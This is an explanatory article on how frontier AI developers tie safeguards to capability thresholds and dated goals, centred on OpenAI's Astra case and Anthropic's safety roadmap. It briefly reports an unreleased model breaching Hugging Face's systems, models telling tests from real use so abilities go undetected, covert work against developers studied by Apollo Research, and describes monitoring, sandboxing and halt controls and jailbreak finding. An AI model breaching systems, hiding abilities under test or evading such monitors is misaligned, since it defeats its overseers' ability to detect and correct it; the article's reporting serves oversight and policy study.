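# Capability-Tied Milestones in Frontier AI Development Plans

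## What a capability-tied milestone is

A capability-tied milestone is a point in an AI development plan at which a model reaches, or is expected to reach, a level of capability for which the plan requires a specific safeguard. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, write these plans, and governments have begun to write similar rules. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as stronger security against theft, filters against misuse, monitoring or limits on who gets access. Developers link safeguards to capability because risk grows with what a model can do. A model that can break into a bank's network needs far more protection than one that can only draft emails, and may need it during training.

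### The four elements

OpenAI reached such a milestone in August 2026 with an upcoming model called Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a published policy on how a developer assesses severe risks and which safeguards it applies. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model belongs at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and execute sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. After Astra's strong results in internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The company had begun to tighten security by isolating test environments, restricting network access, and encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It paused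 the work on Astra that did not meet the new standard.

The case has four elements:

- a capability level (Critical in cybersecurity);
- a date or trigger (here a trigger, tests that could not exclude the level);
- a required safeguard (the stricter security);
- a consequence if the safeguard is missing (the work stops).

A stated level of ability at which a rule or duty changes, like Critical here, is a capability threshold.

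The wording of the trigger affects how early a developer acts. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical when it paused the work; being unable to rule out that level was enough. A developer that waits for proof acts later. OpenAI also had another reason for its measures. A separate, unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra, so it is hard to say how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

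Developers differ most over what happens when a milestone is reached. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set capability thresholds. Two of the nine, Amazon and xAI, had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. In one milestone in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic thinks it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and it expects to have most of a list of safeguards ready by then. The roadmap does not state what Anthropic will do if the systems come first.

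### Milestones with a part missing

Suppose a developer promises that by 1 July 2027, no single employee will be able to copy its model weights. The promise specifies a date but no capability. The advantage is that an auditor can check on 2 July whether the developer kept it. But if the developer has a model worth stealing in March, it can leave that model exposed for four months without breaking the promise. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former roadmap entries, contains real examples. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The deadline did not depend on what its models could do by then.

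The same developer could instead write, "If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, we will not release it until our filters have withstood outside testing." This is an if-then commitment, the usual form in safety frameworks. It includes a capability but no date. It applies whether the capability arrives next month or in ten years, so the developer doesn't need a forecast. However, it doesn't specify when engineers should start building the filters.

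"By the end of 2027 our models will run month-long research projects alone" is a capability goal without a safeguard. It is a product target that doesn't require anyone to make anything safer. Safety planners can still use it to learn what the developer is trying to build and how long they may have to prepare.

A developer could also promise that its best model will move up at most one level on an agreed scale in any twelve months. This limits the rate of progress, giving people more time to find and fix whatever goes wrong. It isn't tied to a particular danger or safeguard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation with a rule of this type. Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Such rules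 are a form of pacing, which means deliberately moderating when developers build models above a given capability level.

### How plans express capability

The most direct way to specify a capability is to describe tasks. OpenAI's Critical level does this, and evaluators turn the description into tests. For example, they give the model a piece of software with a hidden flaw and record whether it finds the flaw. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met a threshold. It also notes that no fixed set of tests is likely to detect every risk reliably. Tests have since become harder to trust. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous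 ability could go undetected.

Results from different tests do not show a trend by themselves because they have no common unit, so researchers use the time horizon. They collect tasks of many lengths, time skilled people on them, and run the model on the same tasks. The model usually succeeds more often on the shorter tasks, and its time horizon is the task length at which it completes a stated share, usually half. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it could replace a person for that long.

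A capability index combines scores from many tests into one number. Its main advantage is that it remains useful after individual tests become too easy. Once every strong model scores near 100 percent on a test, that test no longer distinguishes between them, but the index can give more weight to harder tests. The disadvantage is that a single number doesn't measure any particular ability. A model may gain five points from better mathematics or from better hacking, and someone planning safeguards would want to know which.

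OpenAI has proposed a more basic quantity. In *People must remain in control of the future* the company suggests perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the basis for thresholds that all developers would share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

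perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p ).

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. The result depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so figures from two companies may not be comparable. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this difficulty and also that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

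Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a stand-in for capability. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens. It is attractive to rule-writers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in ability. More compute in initial training still improves models, as Bengio and colleagues note, yet improvements increasingly come from later refinement and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which a count of operations in initial training does not include.

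### Why safeguards need lead time

Lead time is the time between starting work on a safeguard and having it ready. A developer can switch off access to a model in minutes, but security takes longer because it touches nearly every system that researchers use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter standards required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. In mid-August, a significant number of projects were still waiting for engineers to move them to upgraded environments. These delays arose because OpenAI reached its threshold when the safeguard was only half built.

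Anthropic faced the same problem in planning a project that explores running the company's key work on networks isolated from the internet. In May 2026, it wrote that it doubted such networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, so estimates of lead time can also change.

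When capability grows exponentially, work on a safeguard may have to begin while models are far below the level that requires it. If the safeguard has a lead time of L and the measured capability doubles every D, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) while engineers build it. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months, time horizons double every four, and the developer wants the safeguard ready when models reach 80 hours. Capability will grow eightfold in that time, so work must begin when models reach 10 hours. If the doubling time turns out to be three months, models reach 80 hours after nine months and the safeguard is three months late. In 2023 the UK government suggested a partial remedy, a lower "buffer" threshold that triggers action well before models reach the dangerous one. How much lower it should be depends on L and D, so a developer that avoids forecasting dates still needs some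 estimate of how fast capability is growing.

AI may shorten the work. Anthropic reports that its automated system for finding jailbreaks took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat what bounty participants had found in weeks or months, on the eight questions where it compared them. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that automated safety research helps a lot, but argues that the time available still matters even if AI systems do most of the work. Lawmaking also needs lead time, probably more of it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

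### From the first frameworks to proposals for pacing

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that policy's first version to September 19, 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. Between the two, the UK government published guidance for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that already had the main parts of a framework: thresholds set in advance, safeguards for each, and preparations to pause. Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit of May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later; by December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so. Many of the documents were vague. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended this as the way to get workable practices quickly, by releasing an early version, noticing the problems,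 and revising it. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced dated goals when it added a section on a public roadmap to its policy. By August, models were approaching or crossing thresholds that OpenAI had largely written in 2023, and the company was rewriting its framework, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By then OpenAI also described its safeguards as a guide to the pace of development. In September Amodei called on democratic governments and industry to govern that pace together, and on November 30 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. Hours later OpenAI published its own proposal, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces to a November 22 essay by Pachocki.

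### Four views of the link

There are four views on how to tie safeguards to capability. The first is that developers should state capability thresholds and act when tests show that a model has reached one, or may have. The second is that they should publish dated safety goals and work towards them regardless of what models can do in the meantime. The third, scenario-based target setting, would derive those dates from several described futures so that the plan does not depend on one forecast. The fourth would limit when a capability may arrive, so that development moves only as fast as safeguards are ready.

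The choice among them depends partly on measurement. A date is a guess if nobody can tell when a capability will arrive, and a threshold is not much better if nobody can tell whether it has arrived. The choice also depends on how much AI differs from the physical systems that people forecast well, because planning methods that work for those systems may not work for AI. Finally, it depends on whether developers keep to their milestones when doing so costs money or means losing a lead over a rival.

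## Safeguards triggered by demonstrated capability

Developers usually tie safeguards to demonstrated capability through if-then commitments, which name a capability and a safeguard but no date.

### The case for leaving dates out

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on such commitments in 2023, argues that people can agree on safeguards even though they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Suppose one person expects a model next year that can guide a novice to a biological weapon, and another thinks such a model is decades away. They will never agree on a date by which a developer must have strong filters, but both can accept a promise to have the filters in place if the model appears. The first expects the promise to bring safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little beyond running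 the tests.

Testing models' capabilities has a small cost, because good tests take skilled people and time. It costs far less than a promise to add safeguards by a fixed date, such as 2027, which makes a developer buy expensive security whether or not any model needs it. If safeguards are tied to capability and AI progress stalls, the developer keeps testing but never has to build them.

The other advantage of these safeguards is that they don't depend on good forecasts, which are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, reviews the record. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year. An older analysis of 95 predictions could not distinguish experts'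 forecasts from those of non-experts. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards around the earlier survey would have had to redo the schedule a year later.

Sarma and colleagues want each kind of policy to respond to the event relevant to it. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Much of the help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, but governments need to build the systems to deliver it before then. Safety and security measures should follow demonstrated capability. A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, because someone could steal it before the developer sells access to it.

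They want the trigger to prompt a reassessment, however, rather than an automatic response. For example, if AI systems could complete multiweek software projects alone, planners should revisit any plan that assumes slow progress. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and policy did not change dramatically. They think that thresholds are difficult to specify in advance, that people dispute what it means when a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

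They also advise safety planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being caught unprepared is much worse than building tests too early. This still requires a little forecasting, because planners have to know which timelines are plausible, though not which one is right.

### From threat model to decision

The process starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. In Karnofsky's main example, the threat is a model that gives expert advice to someone who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon.

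The developer then sets a capability threshold based on the threat. In Karnofsky's example, the malicious user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Without such numbers, two evaluators could draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

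The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators can approximate it by giving novices laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute and comparing them with a control group that has no model, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use much easier tasks, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology. These tests are useful as early warnings. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but evaluators need to look harder at one that does well, because it may or may not be dangerous. The tests only work if evaluators try hard to get the model's best performance, because a model that fails today may succeed with better prompts, further training or more tools.

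The early-warning tests are easier than the dangerous tasks themselves, so the developer can leave a safety margin. It acts when a model passes the tests, while the model is probably still below the capability threshold.

The safeguards in this example have to keep users from getting the dangerous advice out of the model and keep thieves from taking its weights, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. To test the filters that block the advice, a developer can hire a red team to try to break them, and accept the filters only if the team fails.

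Finally, the developer decides whether to proceed. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot provide the safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and finds that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

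### How wide the margin must be

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger, the developer does nothing, and capability grows for six months before anyone looks again. If T is the time between tests and D is the doubling time, capability grows in that gap by a factor of

2^(T/D).

If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. METR estimated in January 2026 that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which gives a factor of about 4. The margin has to be larger than this growth. If models become dangerous at a time horizon of 80 hours, the trigger must be below 28 hours at the slower rate and below about 19 hours at the faster one.

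This only ensures that the developer notices in time. A trigger at 28 hours could go off on the day the model reaches 80, leaving no time to build the safeguard. To leave room for a safeguard with lead time L, the margin must cover growth by a factor of 2^((T+L)/D). In the previous section's example, work on a twelve-month safeguard had to start at 10 hours, assuming continuous measurement. If tests are six months apart, it has to start at 3.5 hours.

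| Time between tests | Doubling time | Lead time | Highest safe trigger for an 80-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | none | 28 hours |
| 6 months | 89 days | none | 19 hours |
| 6 months | 4 months | 12 months | 3.5 hours |
| 1 month | 4 months | 12 months | 8.4 hours |
| 6 months | 89 days | 12 months | 1.1 hours |

Monthly testing recovers most of what is lost to gaps between tests, which is a good reason to have cheap automated tests. OpenAI now combines these with occasional deeper studies by experts. The table assumes that capability grows smoothly and is measured exactly. In practice, new models bring jumps in capability and researchers dispute the measured values, so a careful developer would set the trigger threshold even lower.

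A wide margin means the developer starts expensive work early. In the third row, it starts when its models are at less than a twentieth of the danger level. The sceptic who signed up because they expected to spend little beyond testing may feel cheated.

### Thresholds at three developers

OpenAI sets two levels for each kind of capability it tracks most closely. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A High model needs security controls during development and further safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never intends to release it. As of April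 2025, OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, so its framework requires it to halt further development at every Critical level until it does.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses the lower level, High, as an early warning. A model reaches High when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and wants to have made significant progress on them when a model reaches High.

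Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. METR explains that each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. The company has such levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It pairs them with alert thresholds, which are scores on early-warning tests that a model is expected to reach before the critical level. Under the 2024 version of the framework, quoted in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, if a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind could pause development or deployment, or add other measures, such as more precise early-warning tests. The second option is sensible when the first test was crude, but it also gives a developer under commercial pressure a way to keep going.

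Anthropic's original policy, which it rewrote in 2026, defined AI Safety Levels modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The third level, ASL-3, required security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model weights and states could do so only at significant expense. It also required strong protection against misuse, including limits on how long the company could take to respond to a jailbreak. One threshold in a later version was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development if necessary to keep these commitments.

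OpenAI and Anthropic specified in advance which safeguards a model at a given capability level would need, at least for the lower levels. In 2024, Google DeepMind left that choice for later. Outsiders can more easily check a commitment that matches each level with specific safeguards, but a developer that chooses those safeguards too early may choose the wrong ones.

### From High to Critical in seven months

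OpenAI's models have since moved through both cybersecurity levels. In February 2026 the company launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as High, according to the model's system card. The framework therefore required High-standard security, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Since OpenAI launched the model, it must have judged that the safeguards required for release were ready.

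Six months later, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity risk for Astra, and this time some safeguards were not ready. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that the evidence came from several days of preliminary tests and from assessments by outside experts. Many projects had to stop until engineers could move them to better-protected environments.

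Monitoring was further along. After the finding, OpenAI extended an existing system to every use of Astra that involved tools. According to Help Net Security, the system inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. When an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

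After further tests gave OpenAI more evidence, its *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, was the first to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. A developer that waited for the designation before tightening security would have started 25 days later than OpenAI did.

Developers can influence how much work the instruction to halt development requires them to stop, because they choose when to classify a model as Critical and when to call their safeguards "specified". In August, OpenAI continued the Astra training and evaluations that met the new security standards. This did not break the rule, because the company had not yet classified the model as Critical.

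### Evidence of safety before each stage

By late September, OpenAI wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that they should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously.

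Weak tests may fail to detect a dangerous ability, and with a capability threshold alone, work then carries on. If the developer must make a safety case, work should stop, because weak tests can't support its argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if the company followed them fully.

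In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes, which limit what it can reach. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) adds that the company no longer connects the environments in which it trains frontier models to the live internet. A new "Control Room" can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During internal deployment, staff can give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, protections built into its systems and real-time monitoring. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The company accepts that requiring stronger evidence during training slows releases.

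These reviews cover a case that the original if-then form misses. A model's abilities may not change between research and internal deployment, so the move would not trigger a capability threshold. But the model can do much more damage once it can read the company's code, and the review comes before it gets that access.

Outside assessors can also judge OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

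### Whether the warning comes early enough

The main objection to capability triggers is that engineers start building a safeguard only when the model is already close to the threshold. If it takes a year to build and the model reaches the threshold in six months, the developer must either stop or continue without the safeguard. The Astra case supports this objection. OpenAI was still moving projects to secure environments when a model appeared to reach its Critical threshold, sixteen months after the company published that threshold in its current form.

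Defenders can reply that this trigger was badly placed, and that earlier tests and a larger margin would have given the engineers the year they needed. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement works this way. Anthropic's experience also suggests that a threshold can prompt work long before a model reaches it. The company wrote that several teams, including security, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its first ASL-3 models. If the safeguards are still late, a developer that keeps its promise will stop, so its poor planning causes a delay but doesn't expose the public to the model.

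This reply is only partly convincing, because the right margin depends on a doubling time that the developer can only estimate. Suppose the developer assumes four months and sets its trigger at 3.5 hours, as in the table. If the true doubling time is 89 days, models reach 80 hours after about thirteen months instead of eighteen, and in the worst case the safeguard is almost five months late. That delay is shorter than the 13-year shift in the survey, but long enough to matter.

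Another worry is that people get used to each threshold as models pass it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise that someone might have written in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this, or nearly, and the post concludes that companies should now pause. Nobody made that promise, and it is easy to pick a suitable threshold in hindsight. Still, the example fits Sarma and colleagues' observations about milestones that passed without a change in policy. A written threshold is harder to ignore, since outsiders can hold a developer to it, and OpenAI did restrict its work when Astra approached one.

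Karnofsky concedes that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, so people who think catastrophe is imminent may find any such scheme too lax. He also thinks the approach suits sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents. For safeguards that take years to develop, he suggests that developers predict when their models will cross a threshold and staff their teams to be ready by then. These safeguards will therefore need an internal schedule, even if the public commitment has no date.

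## Dated safety goals in developers' plans

A developer that expects to need a safeguard can publish a target date for having it in place. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

### What a date adds

To keep the promise that no single employee will be able to copy a developer's model weights, the security team has to design the controls, the infrastructure team has to rebuild systems around them, and researchers have to give up tools they use every day. None of these teams gains much by moving first. Anthropic hopes that a public goal will act as a "forcing function" in such cases, where many departments have to coordinate but report to different managers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that this work can require sacrifices and conflict with immediate commercial priorities.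 A team that has publicly promised to finish by July has a better case for more engineers than one that can only say its work is important.

Anthropic cites its ASL-3 protections as evidence, because it thinks an earlier version of the policy helped it finish them. But that version tied the protections to a capability threshold, so the example is better evidence for public commitments in general than for dated ones.

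Dates have a clearer advantage for slow work, because a team with a deadline can count back from it and start at once. It doesn't have to wait for agreement on how capable the models are, which has become harder to judge. One of Anthropic's old thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

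Thresholds also give a developer a reason not to admit that it has crossed one, if crossing it forces the developer to buy expensive security or stop work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this incentive as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. A developer with a dated goal has to do the same work whatever its models can do, so it loses less by being candid about them.

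However, deadlines can make work worse. Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and reported that the extra time had improved the results. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

### How version 3 of Anthropic's policy works

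Anthropic introduced the roadmap in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The new version drops the accompanying promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, including key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

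For each capability threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, which Anthropic does not promise to do alone.

The lists differ greatly for automated AI research. On its own, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, monitor its internal AI development, assess its models' alignment, get better at finding jailbreaks, and publish what it learns. It wants the industry to go much further, with each developer making a strong argument that its models will not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including malicious employees with the highest level of access and teams backed by leading states. Anthropic expects this to require roughly RAND Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against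 states that try to steal model weights.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it is about to develop a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until it matches them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy leaves out the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead.

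The policy also requires Anthropic to maintain the roadmap and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and list changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

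### The goals and their dates

Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026 and has since added four. It last updated the list on October 19.

| Area | Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Choose and start one to three "moonshot" projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed by April 2 |
| Security | Moonshot project: work out what extreme security would require and cost | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved" |
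| Security | Moonshot project: build a prototype that proves which model weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Completed |
| Security | Make most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open |
| Safeguards | Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 |
| Safeguards | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bounty participants combined | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6 |
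| Safeguards | Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Several areas | Keep central records of AI development and use AI to check them | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Alignment | Check training data and models against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired |
| Policy | Publish proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | July 1, 2026 | Completed by July 8 |
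| Policy | Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Open |
| Policy | Propose ways to target the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | Open |

Claude's constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The central records are part of what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic wants to log all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or the AI systems themselves. The automated investigations would run with little or no human involvement and look for patterns of misuse across many users, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.

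In the roadmap, Anthropic connects these goals to its forecast that automated research could arrive as soon as early 2027. It expects to have finished most of them by then, including the moonshot projects, the jailbreak finder, the automated investigations, the policy proposals, the central records and the alignment audits.

That list does not include the broad security goal, which is meant to harden Anthropic's systems against attempts to steal its weights or tamper with its training. The goal's target date of July 1, 2027 is probably too late. If automated research arrived at the earliest date Anthropic considered plausible, the company could be on schedule with every goal and still lack many of these protections.

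### What Anthropic met, moved and dropped

By October 19, Anthropic had completed four of the eight original goals and retired one, leaving three open. The first two to come due, starting some projects and writing a report, were easy, and Anthropic had said from the beginning that it was highly confident of meeting both. The report was supposed to lead to a further goal on data retention or an announcement that there would be none. In May the company announced that it would not set one, because it thought other internal processes already put enough pressure on the work. That may be true, but outsiders can't see those processes, and they could have checked whether Anthropic met a dated goal.

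The jailbreak goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it. Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties on eight questions and three generations of the filters that protect its models, and reports that the system won 23 of the 24 pairings and tied one. The goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison used only the filters against biological weapons. Still, Anthropic finished a difficult research project almost three months early, which is the best result in the archive.

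Ten days before the first stage of the extreme-security project was due, Anthropic postponed it from May 15 to September 30 to put the resources into the broader security goal. When it later declared the project "broadly achieved", it had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it needed, but it had not focused on physical security, which was part of the original plan. The other moonshot project finished on time. Its prototype checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an attacker had altered a model after training.

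The alignment goal had the weakest outcome. Anthropic assessed its models against the constitution and made interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, an important part of the assessment. It also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had promised to review a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but it stopped doing these reviews routinely because they found nothing that its existing checks had missed. On October 19 it retired the whole goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

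Alignment is now the only one of the four areas without a target date. Anthropic still makes a smaller promise, to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Because that deadline is tied to deployment, it can't fall behind the models the way a fixed date can.

Some changes made the roadmap easier, but in October Anthropic expanded the July 2027 security goal to include the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening goals simply because it can't meet them, and it keeps the old wording online so that readers can compare versions. This is good evidence that Anthropic reports its changes, but much weaker evidence that setting dates speeds up the work, since nobody knows when the jailbreak finder would have been ready without a target date.

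### Who grades the results

Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges whether it has met them, and decides what to redact from the public roadmap. All full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version. The Trust is a governance body that can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. About once a year, Anthropic will also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review won't cover the outcomes.

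Unless the trust asks for one, an outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that the public can't properly assess its conclusions. Anthropic has allowed more scrutiny than this requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other internal data, when Anthropic had not designated any model as crossing the threshold.

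But the public can check only part of METR's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's related report on the speed of its research. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. He also promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its own policy.

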